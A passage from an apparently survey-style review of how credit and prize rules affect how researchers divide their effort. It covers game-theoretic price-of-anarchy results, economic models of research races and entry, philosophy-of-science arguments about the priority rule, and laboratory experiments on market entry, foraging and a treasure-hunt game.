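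The fractions f(1), f(2) and so on also appear in these conditions in a simple form, so we can find the best rule directly with a second linear program that has only n + 1 unknowns.

The method also covers attempts that can fail. Suppose everyone succeeds with the same probability p on every item and earns their marginal contribution. Paccagnan and Marden's formula for this rule then gives a price of anarchy of exactly 1 + p for any group of more than one person. If a tenth of attempts succeed, people lose at most about 9% of the value. Under equal sharing, the price of anarchy approaches 2 in large groups, however small p is. This is a strong argument for rewarding marginal contributions on hard research problems, where most attempts fail.

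*Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021) gives a general limit for the best rules of this type. The ratio is 1/(1 − c/e), where c is the proportion by which an extra person's contribution falls between the first person on an item and the last. If extra people add nothing, c is 1 and the ratio is Gairing's 1.58. If the last person adds half as much as the first, c is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.23.

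The smoothness argument for equal sharing gives too loose a bound for the sole-finder rule and Gairing's rule. Its last step replaces total pay with total value, but under these rules the sponsor pays out less than the total value. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) uses the actual payments instead, in games where people incur costs. Its version of the argument gives the exact ratio for these games and still covers lotteries and no-regret learning.

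### Misallocated credit

Scientific communities can seldom withhold credit for a discovery just because two groups made it. In *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, Kleinberg and Oren keep shared credit and show that two practices that look like faults can correct the inefficiency it causes. One gives some questions more credit than their importance deserves, and the other gives some researchers more credit than others for the same work.

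Extra credit for less popular projects is the more obvious repair. If the foundation gives the item worth 4 a credit of 6, Ada prefers it to half of the 10, and the pair split up. The smaller item's true value is still 4, so the total is 14. When everyone is equally able, the foundation can find the right credits by working out how many people a coordinator would put on each project, then setting the credits so that everyone would expect the same amount at those numbers. If too many people chose one project, each would get less than this amount, while some other project would be short of people and offer at least this amount to anyone who joined. People would keep moving until the numbers were right. Projects that the coordinator would leave out must offer less than this amount even to a lone researcher.

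The credits needed to match a coordinator's choice depend on the number of people. Suppose each attempt succeeds half the time. With three people, a coordinator would put two on the item worth 10 and one on the item worth 4, and people choose the same split if the smaller item carries a credit of 8. With two people, a coordinator would put both on the item worth 10, but the same credit of 8 would lead one of them to switch. Working alone on the smaller item would earn that person 4 on average, compared with 3.75 for sharing the larger one.

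Unequal credit works by ranking researchers. Suppose that when Ada and Ben both solve a problem, Ada gets 100 times as much of the credit. Ada chooses the problem worth 10, since Ben would barely reduce her credit by joining her. Ben would get only about 0.1 by joining, so he chooses the one worth 4. If attempts succeed only half the time, Ben can expect slightly more than 2.5 from joining Ada, because he gets all the credit when she fails. The smaller problem would give him an expected 2, so he joins her, which also adds more to the expected total. With more people, each person's credit is large compared with that of everyone ranked below them and negligible compared with that of everyone above. Each person therefore earns almost exactly what they add to the work of those above them. When people are equally able, this reproduces the coordinator's one-at-a-time assignment, which is the best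 allocation.

Kleinberg and Oren connect this with what the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect, the tendency of famous scientists to get most of the credit for work that others also did. But their proof relies on extreme inequality. For ten people, whole-number values up to 10 and even odds of success, the proof requires each person's weight to be about 160,000 times the next person's. Much smaller gaps may be enough in many cases, as they are for Ada and Ben. Even so, the model gives little support to actual credit gaps, which reflect reputation and were not designed to spread people out.

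In a student project at Stanford, Carmon and colleagues account for how researchers feel about being scooped by subtracting a "scoop penalty" from their credit. The penalty grows with a project's importance and with the chance that somebody else succeeds at it. With one of the settings they suggest, if every attempt succeeds, joining Ben on the 10 would bring Ada 5 in credit minus a penalty of 2.3, which is less than the 4 she can get elsewhere. They prove that a suitable penalty keeps the ratio below 1.5 for any number of identical researchers, as long as nobody randomises. For researchers who differ in ability, they could prove only a bound of 2.5, which is weaker than the bound of 2 that holds without a penalty.

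### What the rules ask of a sponsor

The sole-finder rule has the strongest theorems but is hard to apply, partly because the sponsor has to know whether somebody else made the same discovery. If Ada publishes first, Ben usually stops work, and nobody learns whether he would have succeeded. Ada then looks like a sole finder and collects the whole prize. When two equally fast people race, each wins half the time and so expects half the value, the same as under equal sharing. For the rule to help, the sponsor would have to find out who was working on what before the result came in, for instance by having people register their projects.

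Even when the sponsor can detect duplicates, the finders have a reason to hide them. If Ada and Ben have both solved the problem worth 10 and both come forward, they get nothing. If Ben keeps quiet, Ada can claim the 10 and give him half. Knowing this in advance, both will choose the problem worth 10 over the one worth 4, just as they did under equal sharing. Ben can also threaten to come forward, since Ada would lose her prize and he would lose nothing. Finders could collude in the same way under Gairing's rule, but they would have less to gain, because two people who both come forward still collect 8.36 of the 10. Nakajima lists collusion, side payments and the difficulty of deciding who found what among the obstacles to using such a rule literally.

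The sponsor must also be willing to withhold a prize for work that succeeded. This never happens in an optimal equilibrium, where nobody collides, but people without roles collide often. In the lottery over items worth 10 and 6, Ada and Ben choose the same item 53% of the time and earn nothing when they do. On average, the sponsor keeps 4.75 of the 12.25 they produce, and their pay is a third lower than under equal sharing. The models assume that people take part whatever they earn, but real researchers could find other work.

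A fixed fee would deal with much of this. If the sponsor returned the 4.75 it expects to keep by promising each person about 2.4 in advance, regardless of what they choose, their incentives would stay the same and their average income would be 6.1, against 5.6 under equal sharing. Salaries with a bonus for unique results would roughly approximate this. The bonus would still be risky, and people who dislike risk choose the 6 more often because a collision is less likely there. The effect is small here. If they value money by its square root, the chance of taking the 10 falls from 62.5% to about 56%, and the expected total falls from 12.25 to 12.19.

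The rules also differ in how much the sponsor needs to know. Under the sole-finder rule and Gairing's rule, the sponsor needs to know the value of each item and how many people succeeded, but not who is good at what or how many people are looking. Extra credit for neglected projects requires more information, because the sponsor must first work out the best allocation, which depends on the number of researchers and their chances of success. Collet and Korman object to extra credit because it requires this head count. They object to unequal credit because it pays people differently for the same work and requires a central authority to decide who gets more.

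None of these rules can correct a mistaken value. For example, if a sponsor offers prizes of 10, 5 and 4 for three items, but the second is really worth 3, two people under the sole-finder rule will choose the first and second items and produce 13. They could have produced 14 by choosing the first and third.

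## Economic models of races, entry and the choice of research direction

Rewards affect how many people take part, how much they spend and which methods they try, as well as which items they work on. A group can therefore put in too much or too little effort overall even if it divides that effort well among the items. Economists have studied these choices since the 1970s, mostly as races in which the first to succeed takes the whole reward.

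### Three scientists and one prize

Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, model scientists who can either join the race to solve a big problem or continue their ordinary work. Each has some "scientific capital", which covers skill, equipment and staff. In the paper's example, Alice has 10, Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. Joining costs 4, and whoever solves the problem first gets a prize of 20. While the race lasts, each unit of capital also costs 1 per unit of time, because its owner could have used it elsewhere.

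If the people in the race have a total capital of H, they take an average of 5/H units of time to solve the problem, where 5 is its difficulty. Each person's chance of winning is their share of H. A group with more capital spends faster but finishes sooner, so the total running costs average 5 whoever takes part. That leaves 15 of the prize, which people expect to share in proportion to their capital, and each of them has also paid 4 to join.

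| Who joins | Alice | Bob | Carol | Joint payoff | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0.50 |
| Alice and Bob | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0.33 |
| Alice and Carol | 6.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 7 | 0.36 |
| All three | 3.9 | −0.05 | −0.84 | 3 | 0.26 |

It is an equilibrium for Alice and Bob to join the race, since either would lose by dropping out and Carol would lose by joining. Alice and Carol joining is also an equilibrium. Bergstrom and colleagues argue that Bob is more likely to be Alice's rival, because he has more to gain than Carol by joining and would lose less by joining when he shouldn't.

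Bob gains 1 by joining, while Alice loses 5. Their joint payoff falls from 11 to 7, and the difference is Bob's entry cost. In return, the expected time falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Since Bob saves a sixth of a unit of time at a cost of 4, his entry is worthwhile for society only if having the solution one unit of time sooner is worth more than 24. (The paper's formula for this case leaves out a division by the two groups' capital and would put the threshold at 0.16.)

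By the same reasoning, society would want Carol to join as well if speed were worth more than 57. But the scientists respond only to the prize and their own costs, so Alice and Bob join whether speed is worth 10 or 100. That is one scientist too many if speed is worth 10 and one too few if it is worth 100.

### How newcomers can use up a prize

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, analysed races in which firms pay for their research in advance and only the first to succeed is rewarded. He found that too many firms enter when entry is unrestricted.

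Suppose that an invention is worth 100 and the interest rate is 10% a year. Any firm can pay 4 to set up a laboratory, which working alone would take ten years on average to make the invention. With m laboratories, the invention's expected value, discounted for the wait, is 100m/(m + 1), and each firm's equal share is 100/(m + 1). Firms keep entering as long as their share is at least 4, so 24 of them enter. The invention arrives after about five months on average and has an expected discounted value of 96, but the laboratories also cost 96, so the expected net gain is zero. A coordinator would set up four laboratories and wait two and a half years on average, for an expected net gain of 64.

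The fifth firm to enter raises the discounted value by only 3.3, less than its cost of 4. It enters anyway because it expects to earn 16.7, most of which would otherwise have gone to the first four firms. The bound of 2 from the worst-case proofs does not apply here, because it covers only people whose effort is already paid for.

This doesn't mean that there is too much research overall. Inventors seldom capture the full value of their inventions. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) cites an estimate that society's return on innovation is about twice the private return. If the invention were worth 200 to society and the winner still earned 100, a coordinator would set up six laboratories, so 24 would still be far too many. But if a laboratory cost 60, no firm would enter, because even a lone firm would expect to earn only 50, although society would expect to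 gain 100 from its laboratory. Too many firms therefore tend to enter when research is cheap and the invention is lucrative, while expensive research may attract none even when it would benefit society.

### Projects that are too similar or too risky

A race can push competitors towards the wrong projects even when the right number of them enter. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, fix the number of teams at two and give the winner the full social value of its result, which rules out excess entry and underpayment as causes. Society benefits only from the better result, since nobody needs the second-best way of making something, and the team with the better result takes the whole reward.

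Suppose Ada and Ben both know a standard method that works half the time, and if it works for one, it works for the other. If both use it, each expects 0.25 of the credit, because they succeed half the time and are equally likely to be first. Ben could instead try an unusual method that works 30% of the time, independently of whether the standard one works. The chance that somebody succeeds would rise from 50% to 65%, but Ben's expected credit would fall to 0.225, so he stays with the standard method. Ada would have gained from the switch because she would have succeeded alone more often.

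Dasgupta and Maskin prove the general version of this. When a team moves away from its rival's approach, the rival becomes more likely to succeed if the team fails. Society benefits from this but the team doesn't, so the two teams choose approaches that are too similar. In the example, Ben would switch only if the unusual method worked more than a third of the time, while a coordinator would want him to switch however rarely it worked.

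Dasgupta and Maskin also argue that competing teams take too much risk. Suppose Ben's project gives a result worth between 4 and 5, with all values equally likely. Ada can choose a project like his or a riskier one worth between 3 and 6. Both average 4.5, but only the better result counts, so the riskier choice raises the expected value to society from 4.67 to 4.89. Ada's expected reward rises by more, from 2.33 to 2.61, and Ben's falls. He loses to her more often when his result is good, which outweighs losing less often when it is poor. If the riskier project cost an extra 0.25, Ada would still choose it, although it adds only 0.22 to the total. The result holds for other kinds of uncertainty as long as very good outcomes are not too rare compared with ordinary ones. Teams also spend too much on raising their expected results, again because part of what they win comes from the other team.

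Merton found many cases of several people making the same discovery independently. Dasgupta and Maskin warn that these "multiples" don't by themselves show waste, because parallel attempts are reasonable insurance against failure. Multiples also understate the overlap, since historians seldom record the teams that worked on a problem and failed. Dasgupta and Maskin's model predicts too many multiples on average, and they conclude that academics "work on projects which are far too similar".

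### Crowding into hot fields

Hopenhayn and Squintani assume a fixed number of researchers and ask how they spread over many problems of different value. Researchers join problems until the average reward per person is the same on each, whereas a coordinator would equalize the contribution of the last person to join. The two allocations agree if a 1% increase in the number of people raises the chance of discovery by the same percentage on every problem, as in the earlier example with square-root returns. That percentage can't stay constant as more and more people join a problem, because the chance of discovery can't exceed 100%. On crowded problems, an extra person adds little to the chance of discovery but still earns the average reward.

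In the standard model of a race, each researcher has a constant chance of success at every moment. When individuals choose what to work on, the number of people on a problem rises linearly with its value, whereas in the best allocation it rises only with the square root of the value. If the values follow a Pareto distribution, with a few problems worth far more than the rest, a coordinator does at most about 1.2 times as well as individuals choosing for themselves. Individual choice then loses at most about a sixth of the achievable value, which might be too little to be worth correcting.

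The loss can be much larger when researchers move on to new problems after each discovery. One reason is that a problem left unsolved can still be solved later. Suppose there are two researchers, two periods, and two problems worth 3 and 1. One person solves a given problem in a given period with probability 3/8, and two people together solve it with probability 1/2. In the first period, the expected total is 1.5 whether both work on the more valuable problem or they split up. But splitting up leaves better problems for the second period, raising its expected value from 1 to 1.05. Both researchers choose the more valuable problem anyway, because each gets only half the benefit of leaving good problems for later. In a large group, each would get almost none of it.

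The other reason is the cost of moving. Suppose moving to a new problem costs 0.1, and the least valuable problem that anyone works on is worth 2. Researchers will keep joining a problem worth 10 until there are 80 of them. When somebody solves it, all 80 must move again, which costs 8 in total and leaves a net value of 2, the same as the least valuable problem. Halving the cost of moving doesn't help, because twice as many people join.

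Hopenhayn and Squintani make a rough calculation based on estimates of what patents are worth. With a moving cost of 1 million, researchers achieve 28% of what a coordinator would, so the coordinator does 3.6 times as well. As the moving cost shrinks towards zero, researchers achieve 17%, and the ratio rises to about 6. These numbers depend heavily on how unequal the problems are. As the moving cost approaches zero, the ratio approaches the average value of the problems that researchers take on divided by the value of the least valuable one. If they take on the better half of all new problems, this is about 6 with the spread of values that Hopenhayn and Squintani assume, but only 1.6 if the logarithms of the values vary a third as much. If the moving cost is exactly zero, there may be no loss, because everyone can work on the best problem and then the next best, as a coordinator would want.

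Patents don't solve this, because it arises from nobody owning the problems, and patents only give people rights over solutions. Someone who owned a problem and had to hire researchers to work on it would hire the right number. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest using grants and subsidies to make unfashionable problems more attractive, much like the extra credit for neglected projects in Kleinberg and Oren's project game.

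### Quick inventions and better ones

In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) let firms move freely between projects and find that they still choose the wrong direction. Firms race for easy but less valuable inventions, and they also pursue difficult ones when these let them keep a larger share of the social value. To correct this, a sponsor would need to know about inventions that firms could have made but didn't, because the right prize depends on what a firm gave up as well as on how good its invention turned out to be. According to the abstract reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), patents and prizes may do worse than no policy at all.

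Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2020) argue in *Crises and the Direction of Innovation* that high payoffs in a crisis can worsen the race for quick results by attracting more competitors, who then turn to inventions that are less promising but faster to finish. Their case study is the development of Covid-19 vaccines and treatments.

For example, suppose a team can work on an invention worth 10 that would take it four years on average, or on one worth 3 that would take a year, and the first invention of either kind captures the whole market. A team with no rivals chooses the larger invention. If 15 rivals are all working on the larger invention, the team does slightly better by switching to the smaller one, which raises its expected earnings from 0.625 to 0.632. Its rivals have the same reason to switch, and in the end all 16 teams work on the smaller invention. The public gets an invention worth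 3 in about three weeks, when it could have had one worth 10 in three months.

### Dead ends that rivals keep secret

In all these models people can see which problems are still open. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) studies what happens when a firm discovers that a line of research is hopeless and doesn't tell its rival.

Two firms start on a risky project, such as a new kind of drug, that is either worth a lot or a dead end. There is also a safe project that is worth less. Only successes become public, so if one firm finds that the risky project is a dead end and moves to the safe one, its rival is left to waste time. The rival can still learn from silence, because the longer it hears nothing, the more likely it is that the other firm has failed and left.

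Akcigit and Liu choose numbers to match drug development. The risky project has a one-in-six chance of being worth $1.4 billion, and the safe one is worth $87 million. The stronger firm takes about 15 months on average to get a result, and the weaker one about 38. After 36 months without news from the stronger firm, the weaker firm puts the chance that the risky project is good at 6% and gives up on it, even though the stronger firm may not have finished. The stronger firm learns less from hearing nothing, because its rival is slower, so it keeps going until it gets its own result.

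| Per successful risky drug | Firms keep dead ends secret | Firms share everything |
|---|---|---|
| Research time, both firms together | 14.9 years | 11 years |
| Research spending | $499 million | $382 million |

Secrecy costs the firms 12% to 13% of the profit they could make by cooperating. Nearly all of this loss comes from repeating dead ends, and very little from giving up too early. The loss hardly depends on how much profit the firms are competing for. Even if the safe project brings a profit of only $1, each firm prefers to keep its rival away from it, and together they lose $19.3 million. These figures leave out the harm to patients who wait longer for a drug.

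This would change if each firm received a small payment from its rival for revealing a dead end. In the $1 case, 50 cents to the weaker firm and 20 cents to the stronger one would make both reveal their failures at once. This assumes that a firm can prove it has reached a dead end. Otherwise it could invent one, collect the payment and have the risky project to itself.

In the sixteen-box search, sharing clues drew everyone to the same few boxes. Sharing failures doesn't have this effect, because a published failure rules out one option for everyone without giving anyone a reason to crowd onto another. Two firms may still both choose the safe project, but in this model a coordinator would also assign them both to it.

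### When publishing early slows discovery

Scientists publish partial results because they get credit for them. Bergstrom and colleagues show that this can slow research down if people are free to drop out, even though nobody has to repeat a step that somebody else has published.

In their example, two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, want to know how an infection spread from songbirds to ducks. They must first find the mutations responsible and then work out how these act. The first step earns 60 and costs 1 to enter, and the second earns 30 and costs 6. Daniela has a scientific capital of 10 and Elton has 6, and each step has a difficulty of 15. If they publish each step as they solve it, both work on the first, but Elton does not enter the second because he would expect to earn 5.6 after running costs, less than the 6 it costs to enter. Daniela finishes alone, and the problem takes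 2.44 units of time on average.

If they can publish only the complete solution, the reward is 90 and entry costs 7, so both stay to the end. Each has to work out the first step separately, but the expected time is 2.31, about 5% shorter than if they publish as they go. Bergstrom and colleagues also calculate that society is better off this way, by 55.28 to 51.03, but they discount costs differently in the two cases. Discounting everything in the same way reverses the ranking, with about 54 if the scientists publish as they go and 45 if they don't, because secrecy makes both of them pay for both steps. The example shows that early publication can delay a discovery slightly, but it is weak evidence that scientists should keep partial results to themselves.

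Dropping out is essential to this result. Heesen (2017), in *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game*, studies a similar race in which nobody can drop out. If credit for each step matches its difficulty, sharing every step immediately is an equilibrium, and it is the only one when scientists can't see one another's unpublished progress. Otherwise, the best scientist may prefer secrecy. Suppose two steps earn equal credit but the second takes two-thirds as long. A scientist at least twice as productive as the only rival then does better by hiding the first step to try to claim the credit for both.

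### The case for letting scientists chase credit

Philosophers of science have often been more optimistic. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, begins with the dispute over phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. Kitcher imagines that an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier in 1787 tips the evidence to 0.51 against 0.49 in favour of the rival theory. If all chemists work on whichever theory has more support, they all switch to the rival theory at once. Each chemist's choice is reasonable, but the community would be wiser to keep some people on each theory.

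Kitcher argues that people who want credit will spread out across approaches, because a less popular approach has fewer people to share the credit with. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), defends the rule that gives all the credit to the first discoverer. A second discovery of the same thing is worth little to society, so giving no credit for it matches rewards to what society gains.

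Suppose ten scientists choose between two theories, exactly one of which is right. Anyone working on the right theory has a 20% chance of making the decisive discovery. If several make it, each is equally likely to be first.

| Chance that the favoured theory is right | All work on the favoured theory | Credit-seekers | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 46% | 67% (5 and 5) | 67% (5 and 5) |
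| 60% | 54% | 67% (7 and 3) | 68% (6 and 4) |
| 70% | 62% | 62% (10 and 0) | 70% (7 and 3) |

The percentages are the group's chance of making the discovery, and the numbers in brackets show how many people work on each theory. In Kitcher's case of nearly equal evidence, credit-seekers do exactly as well as a coordinator and much better than people who follow the evidence. At 60% they do about a percentage point worse than a coordinator. At 70% they all work on the favourite theory, and the group does no better than if nobody had cared about credit.

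Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of comparison. Kitcher compares credit-seekers with scientists who all back the likelier theory, while Dasgupta and Maskin compare them with a coordinator. In the table, credit-seekers usually do better than those scientists and worse than the coordinator, though sometimes only slightly worse.

They also differ in how much of the problem they include. Kitcher and Strevens take a community of a given size and ask how it divides itself. Nobody in the table pays to enter, so the group cannot waste money by being too large. In Loury's race, excess entry is the main source of waste, and a rule that gives everything to the winner makes it worse, because each newcomer has a chance of taking the whole reward from the others. The ten scientists also don't move on to a new problem afterwards, and that stage is where Hopenhayn and Squintani find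 their largest losses.

The optimistic argument also depends on what scientists know. In models like those of Kitcher and Strevens, scientists can see how many people are working on each approach and judge how likely each is to succeed. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon argue that slightly weakening two of these models' key assumptions changes how they behave, so they can't show that the priority rule produces the best division of labour. Weisberg summarises this criticism on a project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*. Viola (2015) makes the related point in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that a good division depends on institutions as well as self-interest.

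In the example, the group's chance of success depends heavily on whether the scientists know what others are doing. Suppose the favoured theory has a 60% chance of being right, and each of the ten scientists chooses without knowing that the others are working on the question. Each would expect a 12% chance of success with the favourite and 8% with its rival, so all ten would choose the favourite. The group's chance of success would fall from 67% to 54%, even though the scientists and their desire for credit were the same.

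## Controlled experiments with people and animals

Experimenters set the value of every item, so they can often calculate exactly what a coordinator would achieve and compare it with what people do, which is rarely possible outside the laboratory. But the experiments are simple. Most of those below offer one or two items, or many identical ones, and participants know the values or can learn them within minutes. The participants are mostly students earning between $8 and $40 for a session, and nobody's career depends on the outcome.

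### Entering a market that is too small for everyone

In a market-entry game, each person decides separately whether to enter a market that pays less as more people enter, much like deciding whether to work on an item that others may also choose. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, had 54 students play it for 100 rounds in groups of six. Staying out always paid $8, and each additional entrant cost every entrant $2.

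| People who enter | Each entrant earns | Each person outside earns | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $8 | $48.00 |
| 1 | $10.20 | $8 | $50.20 |
| 2 | $8.20 | $8 | $48.40 |
| 3 | $6.20 | $8 | $42.60 |
| 4 | $4.20 | $8 | $32.80 |

Two people entering is an equilibrium, because either would lose 20 cents by leaving, and a third person would earn $6.20 by entering instead of $8 by staying out. A coordinator would send only one person.

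Groups come close to this kind of equilibrium easily. In *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995) had groups of 20 decide whether to enter a market of known capacity. Individuals followed very different policies, but the group soon coordinated without communicating. *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* later found that the differences between individuals didn't shrink with practice, although the total number of entrants again fitted the equilibrium very well. In *An experimental study of coordination and learning in iterated two-market entry games*, Rapoport, Seale and Winter let people choose between two markets or stay out of both, which is closer to choosing among research problems, and the groups again coordinated remarkably well. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who ran an early version of the game, thought the results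 looked magical until he realised that no other pattern could last.

### Why equilibrium is not efficiency

Reaching the equilibrium doesn't make anyone much better off. When two of the six people enter the market, the group earns only 40 cents more than if nobody had entered, while a coordinator could gain $2.20. The equilibrium therefore loses 82% of what the market could add. The loss is less than 4% of the total the group could earn, but most of that total is the $8 each person can have without the market.

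In the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone enters with probability 22%, the market adds nothing because entering pays $8 on average, the same as staying out. Real groups seem to behave similarly. *Exploration vs Exploitation, Impulse Balance Equilibrium, and a Specification Test* discusses a similar game about a bar that is fun only when few people go, and reports that participation rates in laboratory experiments tend to equalize the expected profits from entering and staying out. This supports equilibrium theory, but it also means that enough people enter to eliminate the advantage of entering.

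In Duffy and Hopkins's nine groups, the average number of entrants was between 1.65 and 2.39, which is near the equilibrium. But people averaged only $7.47 to $7.85 a round, less than the $8 they could have had by never entering and 6% to 11% below the coordinator's average of $8.37. They earned less because the number of entrants kept changing. If one person enters in one round and three in the next, the average is two, but the group earns an average of $46.40 a round instead of the $48.40 it would earn if two people entered every round.

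Groups could avoid these swings by settling who would enter, and whether they did depended on what people could see. In three groups, people learned only their own earnings. In three others, they also knew the rules and saw how many people entered each round. None of these six groups had fully settled into fixed roles by the end. In three more groups, people could also see what each person had chosen. The same two people entered from round 54 onwards in one of these groups, from round 85 in another, and for seven rounds in the third. The learning models that Duffy and Hopkins tested predicted that this extra information would make no difference. It probably helped because people saw that a particular rival always entered and stopped competing with that person.

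Even the groups that settled their roles did no better than the equilibrium with two entrants, and they needed dozens of rounds with the same five companions to settle them. In a more recent experiment, *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, giving everyone information about past crowding did harm at first. In the long run people adjusted, and the group did better than it would have without the information.

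### Too few at the richer site

In the ideal free distribution, foragers spread out until every occupied site is equally good for those at it. Tests of it give foragers a choice of sites. Goldstone and Ashpole (2004), in *Human foraging behavior in a virtual environment*, had groups of 12 to 28 people move around a shared virtual world and compete for food tokens that appeared in two pools. The food was split between the pools 50–50, 65–35 or 80–20. With an 80–20 split and 20 people, the ideal free distribution would put 16 at the richer pool and 4 at the other.

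Experiments usually find undermatching, meaning that too few people go to the richer resource pool. *Sub-optimalities in group foraging and resource competition* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2009) found it with three pools, with a cost for moving between pools, and with pools of different sizes. People matched the resources more closely when switching pools was easy, whereas pigeons do so when switching is hard. Large pools made undermatching worse, apparently because people competed over the whole area instead of dividing it up.

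In an experiment by Goldstone, Ashpole and Roberts (2005), *Knowledge of resources and competitors in human foraging*, too few people used the richer pool when they could see one another but not the food, and too many used it when they could see the food but not one another. Plausibly, a visible crowd puts people off and visible food draws them in, and people need both kinds of information to balance the two.

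Undermatching does not necessarily waste food. Suppose 14 of the 20 people went to the pool with 80% of the food and 6 went to the other. Those at the richer pool would get about 5.7% of the food each and the others about 3.3%. But if both groups picked up everything that appeared, the total would be the same as under the ideal free distribution or a coordinator. The group would lose value only if some food was left uncollected or people wasted effort moving around. These experiments are therefore a better test of the equilibrium than of how much value a group loses.

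*Collective incentives reduce over-exploitation of social information in unconstrained human groups* (2024) examines a more direct cause of waste: following other people to what they have found. Groups of four searched for 240 coins, placed in either 5 rich patches or 15 poor ones. Some people were paid for the coins they collected themselves and others for the group's average. Those paid for the group's average relied less on what other people had found. Sharing the reward removes the gain from taking coins that a companion would have collected anyway.

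Undermatching is also common in animals, but biologists disagree about why. One simulation study attributed it to differences in personality. Netz, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *Details matter when modelling the effects of animal personality*, argue that the study's model had technical faults, and they criticise how the study measured departures from the ideal free distribution and analysed data on mud crabs.

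Cattle depart from the ideal distribution in a different way. In *Exploring dairy heifers' consistency in social motivation* (2025), groups of three young cows could feed from two troughs, one better supplied than the other. The ideal free distribution would have put two at the better trough and one at the other. The 12 groups spent their time as follows:

| Where the three animals were | Share of time |
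|---|---|
| Two at the better trough, one at the other (ideal) | 25% |
| All three at the better trough | 20% |
| All three at the poorer trough | 17% |
| One at the better trough, two at the other | 8% |
| One animal not feeding | 29% |
| None feeding | 1% |

More than a third of the time, all three heifers crowded around one trough and left the other unused. Some groups never split up in the ideal way, while one group did 82% of the time. Two assumptions of the theory look doubtful for cattle. Cattle are herd animals, so feeding alone may have a drawback unrelated to food. They are also not free to feed where they like, because heifers pushed one another away from the troughs, and the less dominant ones were pushed away more often.

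### A treasure hunt with and without claims

In the experiments described so far, everyone knew or could easily learn where the good sites were. In *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025) studied people who had to search for the good sites, and asked whether someone who found one should have an exclusive right to search nearby.

The 154 participants were students in Israel. They searched a board of 2,100 hexagons, of which 5% hid treasures. The treasures always lay in tight triangles of three, which Lampert and colleagues call gold mines. The first treasure found in a mine was worth 320 points, and the other two were worth 80 each. A search in unexplored ground had a 5% chance of success, so its immediate expected reward was 16 points. Beside a known treasure, the chance was at least a third, so the expected reward was about 27 points or more. In every round,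 each player learned their own cost of searching, from 5 to 35 points, and then chose to search or skip. Players could see the treasures that others found, but not their failed searches. Each player played four sessions of 50 rounds.

There were three conditions:

- **Protection** (15 groups of four). Whoever found the first treasure in a mine had the sole right to search the hexagons around it until the mine was empty.
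- **No protection** (15 groups of four). Anyone could search next to any treasure. If two people dug up the same treasure at once, each got only 20% of its value. Three people got 5% each, and four got nothing.
- **Playing alone** (34 people). Nobody else was on the board.

Without protection, someone who finds a new mine does all the costly work but has to compete for the other two treasures. Lampert and colleagues' simulations of rational, fully informed players therefore predicted that protection would make people more willing to look for new mines and less eager to dig beside known ones.

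| | Protection | No protection |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cost at which rational players would look for a new mine | 20 | 15 |
| The same limit for the median participant | 22 | 19 |
| How often people looked for a new mine | 60% | 53% |
| Highest cost at which rational players would dig beside a known treasure | 20 | 25 |
| The same limit for the median participant | 26 | 29 |
| How often people dug beside a treasure they had just found | 78% | 90% |
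| Searches per treasure found | about 7 | 8.4 |

(The paper gives 72% instead of 78% in one place.) The difference in digging beside known treasures was statistically significant, but the difference in looking for new mines was not. Protection therefore gave people little extra reason to explore, although encouraging exploration is the usual argument for it.

Lampert and colleagues explain this by the way people learn from experience. People who repeat a choice many times tend to care more about how often it pays than about how much, and looking for a new mine fails 19 times out of 20. To check this, they lowered the first treasure's value from 320 to 260 for some of the people playing alone, which had no significant effect on how often they searched. Under protection, however, people were 2 percentage points more likely to look for a new mine just after somebody else had found a treasure.

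The clear benefit of protection was better coordination. Without protection, people needed 20% more searches per treasure, because they dug in the same hexagon at the same time or raced for the two treasures left in a mine. So about one search in six was wasted compared with the protected game. When someone claims the surrounding ground, everyone else knows to search elsewhere, which is much of what a coordinator would arrange.

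A coordinator could still have done better than the claims did by sending the player with the lowest cost to a half-finished mine each round. The lowest of four costs averages about 10 points and the finder's own cost averages 20, so under protection finders must pay more or wait for a round when their cost is low. Letting the coordinator pool everyone's failures would have helped much less. Halfway through a session, the other three players would have dug about 45 of the 2,100 hexagons, so a search in unexplored ground would repeat one of theirs only about 2% of the time. Lampert and colleagues recommend that real researchers share their failures, and the case for this is stronger when there are few directions to try, as in Akcigit and Liu's model of drug development.

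No part of the board looked better than any other until somebody found something, so the game leaves out the main cause of crowding described in the earlier sections. It also assumes that a first discovery is worth more than each follow-up, and players could not sell the right to dig. Other experiments on protecting discoveries used more complicated tasks. Lampert and colleagues cite two that found less innovation and lower welfare under protection, and two that found little or no effect.

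The participants also earned less on average than they would have by skipping every round. Their average payment was 29 shekels, 1 shekel less than the fee for turning up.

### Letting someone else try first

Crowding happens when people can take value from one another. When they learn from one another's attempts, they can instead try too little and wait for others to go first, because those who try earn nothing for what others learn.

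*Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) tested this with 100 students in Sydney, in groups of two or three. Each person chose at every moment between a safe option, which gave 10 points a second, and a risky one. The risky option was equally likely to be good or bad. A bad one gave nothing, and a good one gave 2,500 points at random moments, on average once every 100 seconds. Each game ended at a random time, after two minutes on average.

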